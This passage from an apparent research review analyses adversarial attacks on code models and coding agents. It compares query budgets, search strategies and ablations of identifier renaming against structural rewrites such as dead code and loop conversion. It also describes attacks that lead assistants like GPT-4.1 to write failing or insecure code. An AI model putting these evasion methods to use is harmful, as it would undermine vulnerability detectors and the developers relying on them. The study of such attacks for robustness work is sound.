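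The number of options per step, b, can matter more than the number of steps, k. With the 10,000-word vocabulary of the earlier example, the rewrites of Ramakrishnan and colleagues give 70,001 options per step, so a greedy search that tried them all would need about 350,000 queries for five steps. Their attack avoids this by using a gradient to choose the words, which a black-box attacker can't do.

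Strike limits b by keeping at most 30 candidates for each name. It could replace seven names in `countAbove`: the method's name, two parameters and four local variables. The first step tests up to 7 × 30 = 210 candidates, the next 180, and so on, so renaming everything would take up to 840 queries. If no replacement helps, the search stops after two steps and up to 390 queries. Each of Strike's three structural stages ends after at most 12 failures in a row, so a structural search that finds nothing uses at most 36 queries. When Strike fails on a program like this one, nearly all of its queries are for renaming.

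### Producing and checking candidates

A random chain of five steps needs five rewrites but only one query. A greedy search saves the current program, so each new candidate needs only one rewrite. An exhaustive search can also save programs, so chains that begin the same way share their first steps. With b = 20 possible rewrites at each step and k = 5 steps, this sharing reduces the number of rewrites from 16 million to about 3.4 million.

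Applying a fixed rule takes little time, but compiling the result and running its tests can take longer than querying the code model, and so can asking a language model to generate the rewrite. Strike made an average of 5.4 requests to its language model per clone pair, 3.7 per function in vulnerability detection and 4.2 per function in summarization. Each request returns ten versions of a block, so the model wrote an average of 37 to 54 versions per input, depending on the task.

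### When longer chains are cheaper

The number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length k, but the number of queries needed to find one that fools the model depends on how common such chains are. If a share p of all k-step chains fools the model, random sampling takes 1/p queries on average to find one. This average falls if p rises with k, even though there are more chains to search.

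The next table shows this for 20 rewrites under three invented conditions. In the "one rewrite" column, a chain works if it contains one particular rewrite. In the "two in order" column, it must contain two particular rewrites in a fixed order, not necessarily adjacent. In the "one, with spoilers" column, one particular rewrite is again enough, but any of three others cancels its effect, for instance by adding a word that points the model back to the right answer.

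| Chain length | Number of chains | One rewrite | Two in order | One, with spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 queries | impossible | 20 queries |
| 2 | 400 | 10 | 400 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 4.4 | 44 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 2.5 | 12 | 11 |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 1.6 | 3.8 | 37 |

If one particular rewrite is enough to fool the model, a random five-step chain has a 22.6% chance of containing it, compared with 5% for a single step. The space of five-step chains is 160,000 times larger, but finding a success takes less than a quarter as many queries. The trend is stronger when success requires two rewrites in a particular order.

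Lengthening the chain from one step to five reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, because the useful rewrite becomes more likely to appear. Beyond five steps, most chains also contain a spoiler, which reverses the trend. At 20 steps, the attacker needs more queries than with single rewrites.

Invalid rewrites have a similar effect. Suppose each step has a 92.64% chance of preserving behaviour (the pass rate of Strike's control structure replacements), whether or not the chain fools the model. In the "one rewrite" case, a valid success then takes an average of 6.5 queries at five steps, 5.4 at ten and 7.2 at twenty. An attacker with these rewrites would need the fewest queries with chains of about ten steps.

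The table covers only random sampling. A guided search can find the two rewrites much sooner if the first one lowers the model's confidence, and a search that starts with short chains tries longer ones only if the short ones fail.

### Measured query counts

Against CodeBERT, Strike averaged 906 queries per clone pair, 1,505 per function in vulnerability detection and 155 per function in summarization. These averages include failed attacks, which usually take longest. Dividing them by the success rates gives about 2,160 queries per successful attack on clone detection, 1,520 on vulnerability detection and 170 on summarization. Clone detection takes the most queries per success, although vulnerability detection takes more per input.

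The number of queries varies widely between programs. On the BigCloneBench pair where only Strike succeeded, it used 152 queries, while the other four attacks failed after 674 to 2,783.

Duan and colleagues varied the number of versions per block from four, with two kept, to forty, with twenty kept. They also varied the pool of names and the search's patience setting. Success levelled off around the default settings, while some of the larger settings took two to four times as many queries.

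Better candidate rewrites can matter more. When GPT-5-nano wrote the structural rewrites, the average number of queries against CodeGPT on vulnerability detection fell from 1,409 to 332. The success rate also fell, but each success still took only about a quarter as many queries. Using GPT-5-nano made almost no difference against CodeBERT on clone detection.

The best comparison of search methods under one set-up covers only renaming. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025), Wen, Hu and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four classification tasks. They took replacement names either from words similar to the original or from random strings of characters. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

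| Search | Success, similar names | Queries | Success, random strings | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 26.19% | 824 |
| Greedy | 45.14% | 24,916 | 45.68% | 6,112 |
| Beam of width 2 | 46.10% | 43,919 | 47.09% | 10,266 |
| Genetic | 49.28% | 155,205 | 53.22% | 128,656 |
| Markov chain | 38.00% | 177,469 | 45.60% | 73,960 |

Beam search used about 1.7 times as many queries as greedy search, close to the 1.8 that the formulas above give for a width of 2 and five steps. It gained about one percentage point. With similar names, the genetic search gained four points over greedy search but used six times as many queries. The Markov chain method used more queries than greedy search in both settings and did no better in either.

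Greedy search beat random search by almost 20 points but used more than seven times as many queries. Random search might have closed part of that gap with an equal budget, but the table doesn't show how much. The query totals also aren't comparable with Strike's, because the candidate names and counting methods differ. Wen and colleagues say they count the queries used to generate successful adversarial programs, while Duan and colleagues average over all attacked inputs.

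Some of the cost comes from deciding which variable to rename next. Wen and colleagues tested recalculating each variable's importance after every replacement. In the beam search with similar names, with importance measured by trying out replacement names, recalculating raised the success rate from 46.55% to 47.39% and the number of queries from about 46,000 to 162,000. Choosing variables in random order still gave 45.88%.

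An attacker can also avoid most queries to an expensive model by searching on another model and then testing the resulting programs on the expensive one, which takes one query each. In the same experiments, 24% to 33% of the programs that fooled one model also fooled another, depending on the search method.

The number of queries an attack needs in *XOXO* depends heavily on its goal. The attacker renames identifiers in the code that an assistant reads as context, and succeeds if the assistant then writes faulty code. Against GPT-4.1, the greedy search averaged 150 queries on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, and made the model write code that failed a test on 82% of the tasks it had originally solved. On CWEval, where the generated code had to work but contain a security flaw, the search averaged 4,144 queries and succeeded half the time.

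Using the model's confidence saved few queries in these attacks. Against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on HumanEval+, the greedy search, which uses that confidence, averaged 492 queries, while an unguided search over single replacements averaged 501. The greedy search succeeded more often (50.6% vs. 43.5%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the researchers could run only the unguided search because the service doesn't return token probabilities. That search succeeded on 92% of the HumanEval+ tasks, averaging 145 queries, which means that many of the model's failures needed only a single replacement rather than a chain.

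### Running times

Published running times are hard to compare because studies use different hardware, targets and units of work. The following figures therefore give only a rough idea of scale.

| Search | Unit of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CloneGen, random | One C program | 0.06 seconds |
| CloneGen, genetic | One C program | 0.30 seconds |
| CloneGen, Markov chain | One C program | 1.4 seconds |
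| CloneGen, reinforcement learning | One C program | 11.6 seconds |
| Tree search, 2023 rerun | One C++ program | 36 minutes |
| Genetic search on code2vec | One list of rewrites for a sample of 350 files | About 4 hours |

The CloneGen times are averages over the 52,000 programs that Zhang and colleagues rewrote. Only reinforcement learning also runs a clone detector and a network that encodes the program, and its agent chooses again after every rewrite. Once trained, such an agent needs about k choices for a chain of k steps, so its computation per program grows in proportion to the chain's length. Training adds a fixed amount of computation, which is worthwhile only if the agent is used on many programs.

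Applis and colleagues seem to have applied each list to their whole sample of about 680 methods, judging by their computing time. If so, scoring a population of ten lists took about 6,800 predictions. Each population took two to ten minutes, or 18 to 88 milliseconds per prediction. Fifteen generations would have taken about 100,000 predictions to compare only 150 lists.

### When a query is a whole task

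A coding agent given a repository normally returns a fix that either passes the tests or fails them. There is no confidence score to show whether a rewrite has brought the agent closer to failure. The result also varies between runs, so an attacker has to estimate a success rate for each candidate. The code generation attacks in *XOXO* reduced this variation by having the models produce their most likely output each time, but an agent takes many steps, and its framework may not give the attacker that control.

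Mahmud and colleagues ran each variant of a whole task 20 times. At that rate, a greedy search with 20 options at each of five steps would need 100 × 20 = 2,000 runs for one task, and a beam search of width five would need 8,400. Their entire study used roughly 17,000 runs, enough for eight greedy attacks or two beam searches, and even then the attacker could confirm only large drops in the success rate.

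An attacker could save runs by testing every candidate a few times and repeating only the most promising ones. The cost of successful runs often rose on rewritten repositories, so it might also serve as a rough score, although a longer run isn't necessarily closer to failure. Both approaches would increase the risk of keeping a variant that looked promising only by chance.

Time matters as well as the number of runs. An attacker can test random variants in parallel, but a greedy search has to finish each step before starting the next, so five steps take at least as long as five complete runs in a row, however many computers the attacker has.

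### The missing curve

None of the papers on the attacks described here appears to report how success varies with chain length at a fixed number of queries. The nearest evidence is the comparison by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in which five-step chains did much more damage than one-step chains for nearly the same number of queries. That suggests that damaging chains become more common as chains get longer, but the comparison covers only two lengths, and the longer chains also contained more words chosen by gradient.

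In the genetic search on code2vec, the model's F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.45 after four generations, 0.41 after nine and 0.40 after fourteen. Most of the drop came early, when the search was also adding rewrites fastest. Each generation had longer lists of rewrites and used more queries, so these figures don't separate their effects on the score. Each list was also limited to 20 rewrites, which may partly explain why the score levelled off.

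In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, longer chains added almost nothing to the tree search against malware detectors. That search modified compiled programs, so the result may not hold for rewrites of loops and statements in source code.

An experiment to measure the curve could work as follows.

1. Choose a fixed set of structural rewrites that add no names or strings, so that longer chains don't bring in more words.
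2. For each program and for lengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, draw up to 50 random chains. Reject steps that change nothing and remove duplicate programs, so that a chain of length 5 contains five real changes.
3. Compile and test every variant, then query the target model on those that pass. Record the share that fools it, as well as whether any of them does.
4. Run greedy and beam search with the same limits on length and queries.
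5. Shorten every successful chain by removing one step at a time, for as long as the result still fools the model.

The share of successful variants at each length would show whether working chains become more common as chains get longer. Removing steps from a successful five-step chain would show whether it needed all five or succeeded because of one damaging rewrite. There are few distinct short chains, so a budget of 50 queries may cover every single-step variant with some left over. Plotting results for several smaller budgets too would show at which lengths a budget covers every variant.

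For 1,000 programs, the random part would take at most 250,000 queries. Hooda and colleagues report 0.04 seconds per candidate for one clone detector. At that speed, the queries would take less than three hours, plus the time for compiling and testing. The greedy and beam searches would add to this, but the whole experiment would still be feasible for a small model.

Measuring the average effect of chain length is possible for a coding agent but takes much more compute. Running the agent once on each of 20 variants per task at each of five lengths, for the 28 tasks that Mahmud and colleagues took from SWE-bench Verified, would take 2,800 runs per model and framework, plus 560 on the original repositories. Those runs would show how average performance changes with length, but finding the most damaging chain of each length would require repeated runs on every promising variant.

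## Whether structural rewrites find attacks that renaming misses

Structural search pays off only if it breaks programs that renaming leaves intact, but "renaming missed this program" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "misses"

Suppose a clone detector gets `countAbove` right, a renaming attack on it fails, and an attack that also rewrites the loop succeeds.

To show that structural search succeeds on programs where renaming fails, a study needs to run both searches with the same query limit and record both results for each program.

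Structural rewrites add value if, across a whole test set, an attack that combines them with renaming succeeds more often than the same attack with renaming alone. Researchers usually test this with an ablation, in which they rerun the attack with one part removed. A fair ablation also gives the remaining part the queries that the removed part would have used.

A failed search can't establish the impossibility claim, which is that no renaming would have fooled the model on this program. `countAbove` has seven names to replace, and with 30 candidates for each there are about 27.5 billion ways to rename them. Trying them all at 0.04 seconds per query would take 35 years, and a name outside the 30 candidates might still have worked.

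Formal verification methods could settle whether structural rewrites find attacks that renaming misses, because they compute what a model can output over a whole set of allowed inputs. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), which introduced the CARROT attack, describes these methods as experimental and hard to scale to large models. A simpler approach is to test a model whose input first passes through a tool that replaces every name with the same placeholder. No renaming can change this model's answer, so renaming misses every attack that succeeds on it.

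Ablations give a minimum for the number of programs that the full attack breaks and renaming alone does not, which is close to the head-to-head claim. If the full attack breaks 77 programs out of 100 and its renaming half breaks 63, that number is at least 14. It is higher if renaming alone also breaks some programs that the full attack misses. Ablations don't bear on the impossibility claim.

### Removing one half of an attack

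Strike and CODA both combine structural rewrites with renaming, and the researchers behind each attack also tested it with each part removed separately. The table gives average success rates, which Duan and colleagues report over three tasks for Strike and *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* reports over five tasks for CODA.

| Attack and target model | Both kinds | Renaming only | Structural only | Gain from adding structural rewrites |
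|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike, CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% | 13.9 points |
| Strike, CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% | 12.6 points |
| Strike, CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% | 16.4 points |
| CODA, CodeBERT | 73.04% | 62.73% | 35.14% | 10.3 points |
| CODA, GraphCodeBERT | 73.62% | 62.41% | 26.24% | 11.2 points |
| CODA, CodeT5 | 70.96% | 50.74% | 38.21% | 20.2 points |

Adding structural rewrites helped in all six cases, by 10 to 20 percentage points. Renaming did more of the work in every case.

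Structural rewrites and renaming also overlap in the programs they break. Strike broke 28.89% of CodeBERT's programs with structural rewrites alone, but adding those rewrites to renaming gained only 13.9 points. If the full attack breaks every program that either half breaks, then at least 15 of those 28.9 points were programs that renaming would have broken too. The same calculation for the other rows gives a minimum overlap of 47% to 71% of the programs that structural rewrites broke.

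Duan and colleagues also removed Strike's structural stages one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate lost.

| Stage removed | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | 9.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Control structure replacement | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Statement reordering | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Sum of the three losses | 22.7 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| All three stages removed at once | 13.9 | 12.6 | 16.4 |

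The three separate losses add up to more than the loss from removing everything, so some programs must count towards more than one loss. The attack succeeded on these programs only when two or three of the structural stages were present. Each such program adds at most two to the excess, so they make up at least 4.4% of the programs attacked on CodeBERT, 2.2% on CodeGPT and 3.3% on CodeT5. This assumes that removing a stage never helps the attack, which may occasionally be false in a greedy search. With that caveat, these programs are the most direct evidence in either ablation that combining structural rewrites achieves something that a single kind doesn't.

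CODA's ablation also tests a variant that chooses structural rules at random instead of imitating the reference programs. Adding these random changes to renaming made almost no difference on two of the models. The attack success rate was 63.08% on CodeBERT, against 62.73% with no structural rewrites, and 61.98% on GraphCodeBERT, against 62.41%. On CodeT5, random changes added about 7 points, while CODA's guided choice added 20. A tester who tried only random structural changes before renaming could therefore conclude that structure doesn't matter.

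### Whether the budgets were equal

CODA's structural stage doesn't query the target model while rewriting a program, so including it adds only about one query per program. Extra queries therefore explain almost none of the 10 to 20 point gains in CODA's ablation. The structural-only variant builds one rewritten program and checks it, and that single attempt fooled the model on 26% to 38% of programs.

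Strike's query budgets are less even. The structural stages use few queries when they find nothing, so the renaming half had nearly the whole budget, and a lack of queries probably explains little of its shortfall. The comparison is less fair to structural rewrites, which scored 29% to 38% alone, often with only a few dozen queries. Duan and colleagues didn't test a structural search with 900 queries.

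Comparisons with other attacks are weaker evidence, because Duan and colleagues ran each attack with its recommended settings and no common query limit. On clone detection, the renaming attacks ALERT and BeamAttack used more queries than Strike and succeeded about half as often. ITGen, another renaming attack, also did worse than Strike but used fewer queries, so it is unclear how well it would have done with more.

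Strike used dead code to fool the model on one clone pair in 152 queries, while renaming attacks failed on the same pair after at least four times as many. This comparison is limited because Duan and colleagues picked the pair as an illustration and don't report whether Strike's own renaming search would have worked on it.

That last point matters because renaming attacks differ a lot in strength. Across the three tasks and three models, ALERT's average success rate was about 43%, while Strike's renaming half reached about 55%. Better renaming could therefore have broken many of the programs that ALERT missed. It could also have broken many of the 30.7% of programs that only CODA broke in its comparison with ALERT and CARROT. On CodeBERT, CODA led ALERT by 34.6 points, and 24.3 of those remained when CODA only renamed. On CodeT5, however, only 9.8 of 30.0 points remained.

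CARROT's token-level attack, which replaces names, reduced the performance of seven kinds of model by an average of 87.2%, compared with 75.5% for MHM, an older attack that renames variables at random and sometimes accepts a worse candidate. CARROT also needed fewer model calls per success, 192 against 457. Some of the attacks that renaming seemed to miss in 2020 were therefore missed because of MHM's limitations. On defect prediction, renaming alone brought the F1 scores of four of the models almost to zero, so structural rewrites had almost nothing to add.

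### Damage by type of rewrite

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured their eight rewrites separately, applying each one once per method. This shows the effect of each rewrite, which success rates for whole attacks can't. The table shows how far each rewrite lowered the F1 score on one of their Java datasets, from a starting score of 37.8 for the sequence model and 41.4 for code2seq. "Random" means the hole in the sketch was filled at random, and "chosen" means it was filled using gradients.

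| Rewrite | Sequence model, random | Sequence model, chosen | code2seq, random | code2seq, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap in `try`/`catch` | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Insert dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
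| Replace `true` or `false` | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Three structural rewrites rank highest for the sequence model, and two of them also rank above every renaming on code2seq. The comparison understates renaming, though, because each renaming changes one randomly selected name, while a real renaming attack on `countAbove` could change all seven names. The rewrites also differ in how often they apply, since a `try` block can be added to any method but only some methods refer to a field or contain a `while` loop.

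When the attacker could choose the best of the eight rewrites for each method, the sequence model's score fell by 14.5 points, more than with any single rewrite. The three renamings together would lower it by only about 10.6 points even if their effects added up. Structural rewrites therefore seem to contribute at least 4 points in a one-step attack. This estimate is rough because it assumes that no renaming ever improves a prediction, and it doesn't cover attacks that rename several variables.

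Successful chains seem to rely more on changing words than on changing control flow. In Quiring and colleagues' targeted attacks, control-flow rewrites made up 8.4% of the steps in successful chains against the random forest and 9.7% against the LSTM. Template rewrites, which copy names, constants and type definitions from the target programmer or from a list of common ones, made up 38.4% and 48.0%. If the attack had drawn evenly from its 36 rewrites, control flow would have made up 13.9% of the steps and templates 11.1%.

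The share of steps that come from one family of rewrites does not measure how much that family contributes to the attack's success. A template rewrite can rename variables repeatedly, which raises its count, while a single loop conversion might be the step that changes the model's decision. The 2019 study has no ablation by family that would measure each one's contribution. Its targets also favoured name changes, since the task was to imitate a person's coding habits and the LSTM read only words.

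### The objection that dead code is lexical

The three most damaging insertions in the last table all add new words. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the strength of these rewrites to the new tokens, the words and symbols that a model reads. If they are right, calling the rewrites "structural" is misleading, because they are renaming attacks that create their own place for the new word.

The random and chosen columns allow a partial test, because the inserted structure is the same in both and only the word differs. For dead code on the sequence model, choosing the word raises the damage from 4.0 to 7.7, so at least 48% of the damage depends on which word the attacker inserts. The figure is 56% for the print statement and 73% for `try`/`catch`. On code2seq, the corresponding figures are 52%, 63% and 82%.

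Inserting a dead block with a random word still lowers the sequence model's score by 4.0 points, while giving a local variable a random name lowers it by 0.3, so an unfamiliar word alone doesn't explain the drop. The rest could come from the new statement, from the fixed words in it (`if`, `false`, `int`), or from its position. Ramakrishnan and colleagues put the block at the beginning or end of the method, where a network that reads word by word may be more sensitive.

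Separating these explanations would take three versions of the same program. In `countAbove`, they could look like this:

```java
if (false) { count = 0; }        // new statement, no new name
if (false) { int lookup = 0; }   // new statement, new name
int lookup;                      // no new statement: hit renamed to lookup
```

The first version measures the effect of the statement, the third measures the effect of the word, and the second measures both together. If the second did no more damage than the third, the objection would hold for that program. None of the studies described here appears to have compared all three.

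Strike's dead-code stage has the same ambiguity, because its language model writes the inserted lines and can put new names in them. On CodeBERT, removing this stage weakened the attack most. On CodeGPT and CodeT5, removing control structure replacement weakened the attack more than removing the dead-code stage did, and control structure replacement leaves much less room for new words.

### Experiments that change only the structure

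Some experiments avoid the problem because the rewrite adds no name or string. Loop unrolling only repeats words already in the loop. But it did almost no damage by itself, and the rewrites it strengthened all add new words.

Statement reordering is a stricter test because it doesn't add or repeat any code. Strike did 5.3 to 7.4 points worse without its reordering stage, which is good evidence that the order of statements alone can determine whether an attack succeeds on some programs. This doesn't show that reordering can fool a model without the other stages, which were still running.

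CODA's structural-only variant comes closest to an attack by structure alone. It inserts no dead code, and three of its four categories of rewrite (loops, branches and arithmetic) add no names. The fourth moves a constant into a variable, which adds a name, and the published figures don't separate its effect from that of the others. The success rates of 26% to 38% are also averages that include vulnerability detectors with an accuracy of only about 64%, which may change their answer after almost any edit.

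The genetic search on code2vec by Applis and colleagues favoured `if(true)`, which adds no name, but it couldn't search for damaging names. In CloneGen's blanket tests, adding and deleting text hurt the text-based detector most, which suggests that text changes can matter more than structural ones.

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) changed programs more drastically than any valid rewrite could. They reordered each program's words to follow a traversal of its syntax tree, which keeps every word but usually breaks the program. On clone detection, three of the four models lost less than 4 points of F1. GraphCodeBERT, for example, fell from 95.0 to 91.6 or 91.3, depending on the traversal. These models can evidently detect most clones from the words while making little use of their order.

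In the same test, CodeT5's BLEU score for translating code between Java and C# fell from 82.0 to between 8.7 and 11.9, so arrangement matters when the model has to reproduce it. The experiment is weak evidence about attacks, because the scrambled text isn't a working program and the researchers didn't search for a harmful order. Strike succeeded against CodeBERT on 42% of clone pairs, which shows that a model can be steady on average and still fail when someone looks for its weak points.

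Chen and colleagues found that a function's name mattered more for summarization than some of its code. The four models' average scores started between 18.1 and 19.6. Replacing the function's name with a random word lowered them by 4.5 to 6.0 points, while deleting a random part of the syntax tree lowered them by 0.9 to 2.3. This is unsurprising, since a function's name often states its purpose. Deleting code also changes what the program does, so the reference summary may no longer be correct.

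### What the model reads

How much a rewrite changes a program depends on the form the model receives it in. For a model that reads a sequence of words, converting the loop in `countAbove` is a small edit. `for` becomes `while`, the initialisation and the update move, and every other word and symbol stays the same.

Code2seq's input consists of paths between leaves of the syntax tree, so the same conversion is a large edit for this model. If only names and constants count as leaves, `countAbove` has 23 leaves and 253 paths between pairs of them. The `for` node lies on 178 of these paths, and the conversion alters all 178. Renaming `count`, which occurs three times, alters only 63 paths, and only at their ends. The model uses a sample of the paths, so its input contains only a fraction of these changes, but the proportions should be similar.

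Wrapping the body in `try`/`catch` is a smaller edit by this measure. Paths between two leaves in the body don't reach the new `try` node, so they stay the same. Only the 42 paths that connect the two parameters with the body change, and the handler adds a few new ones. This is consistent with the scores for code2seq, which fell by 1.4 points when the wrapping used a random word and by 7.8 when it used a chosen one.

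Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq was harder to make robust because one rewrite can affect several paths at once. But changing many paths isn't enough to fool the model, since unrolling a loop adds many paths and lowered code2seq's score by only 0.4 points.

Rabin and colleagues compared tree-based and graph-based input in three kinds of model that predict method names. They applied six rewrites to the input programs, one at a time. Reordering swaps two branches of the syntax tree, while exchanging loops or replacing a `switch` removes and inserts inner nodes. All the models changed some of their predictions, even after renaming or reordering. For example, code2vec changed its prediction for a comparison method from `compareTo` to `getCount` when the parameter `other` was renamed `var0`.

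GGNN, a network whose input includes a graph of the program's data and control dependencies, changed its predictions less often than the two models that used only the syntax tree. One would expect this, because swapping two independent statements leaves the dependency part of GGNN's input unchanged. The study counted every changed prediction, including changes from one wrong name to another, so its results measure stability rather than attack success.

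CODA's ablation gives weak evidence of a similar effect in later models. GraphCodeBERT takes the data flow between variables as input along with the program text. CODA's structural rewrites alone fooled it less often (26%) than CodeBERT (35%) or CodeT5 (38%). The three models differ in other ways too, so the data-flow input may not be the cause.

Models that read syntax trees are still vulnerable to renaming, because the leaves hold the names. CARROT's renaming reduced the F1 scores of four models on defect prediction almost to zero, including that of ASTNN, which reads small syntax trees. Structural rewrites can also fool models that read only words. The LSTM that Quiring and colleagues attacked had no access to the tree, yet control-flow rewrites made up a slightly larger share of the steps against it than against the random forest. Changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop replaces a word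 that programmers use habitually, and a word-based model can detect the change.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models read tokens, so the results for word-based models are the closest precedent. But large language models are far larger than CodeBERT, and there is little direct evidence on how each type of rewrite affects them. Duan and colleagues attacked the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B without separating the effects of Strike's stages. CODA fooled it on 96.18% of the functions it had labelled correctly, close to Strike's near-perfect rate, but used an average of 1,549 queries against Strike's 806. Both rates are so high, on such a weak detector, that one kind of rewrite could hardly succeed more often than another.

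Renaming alone is often enough to fool larger models. The renaming attacks in *XOXO* succeeded on 82% of the HumanEval+ tasks against GPT-4.1 and 92% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so structural rewrites could succeed on at most another 18% and 8% of tasks. On CWEval, renaming succeeded half the time, leaving more for structural rewrites to find.

The output prediction tests on CruxEval used structural rewrites without renaming, and most models' accuracy still fell. One of the four rewrites was dead-code insertion, which may add new words, and the reported averages combine it with the other three. Structural changes do cause errors in these models, but without a renaming test on the same functions, it is unknown whether renaming would have caused the same errors.

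In CodeMorph, only chains of rewrites lowered StarCoder's accuracy much, which suggests that single rewrites may be too mild a test. The chains could include renaming as well as changes to loops and statements, and Rao and colleagues didn't run a search that used only renaming.

A coding agent searches a repository for words and then decides which files to open, so a rewrite can affect which code it reads as well as how it interprets that code. The decoys that Mahmud and colleagues planted in their repositories affect this word search, so they are a lexical attack even though adding a method changes the syntax tree.

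The Mongoose case from Zhu and colleagues, in which moving a few lines into a helper function misled the agent, is harder to classify. The move added a new name, but it also took the lines out of the place where the agent had previously read them, which renaming can't do. The case still isn't an example of the impossibility claim, because a renaming in the older version of the library might have misled the agent just as well.
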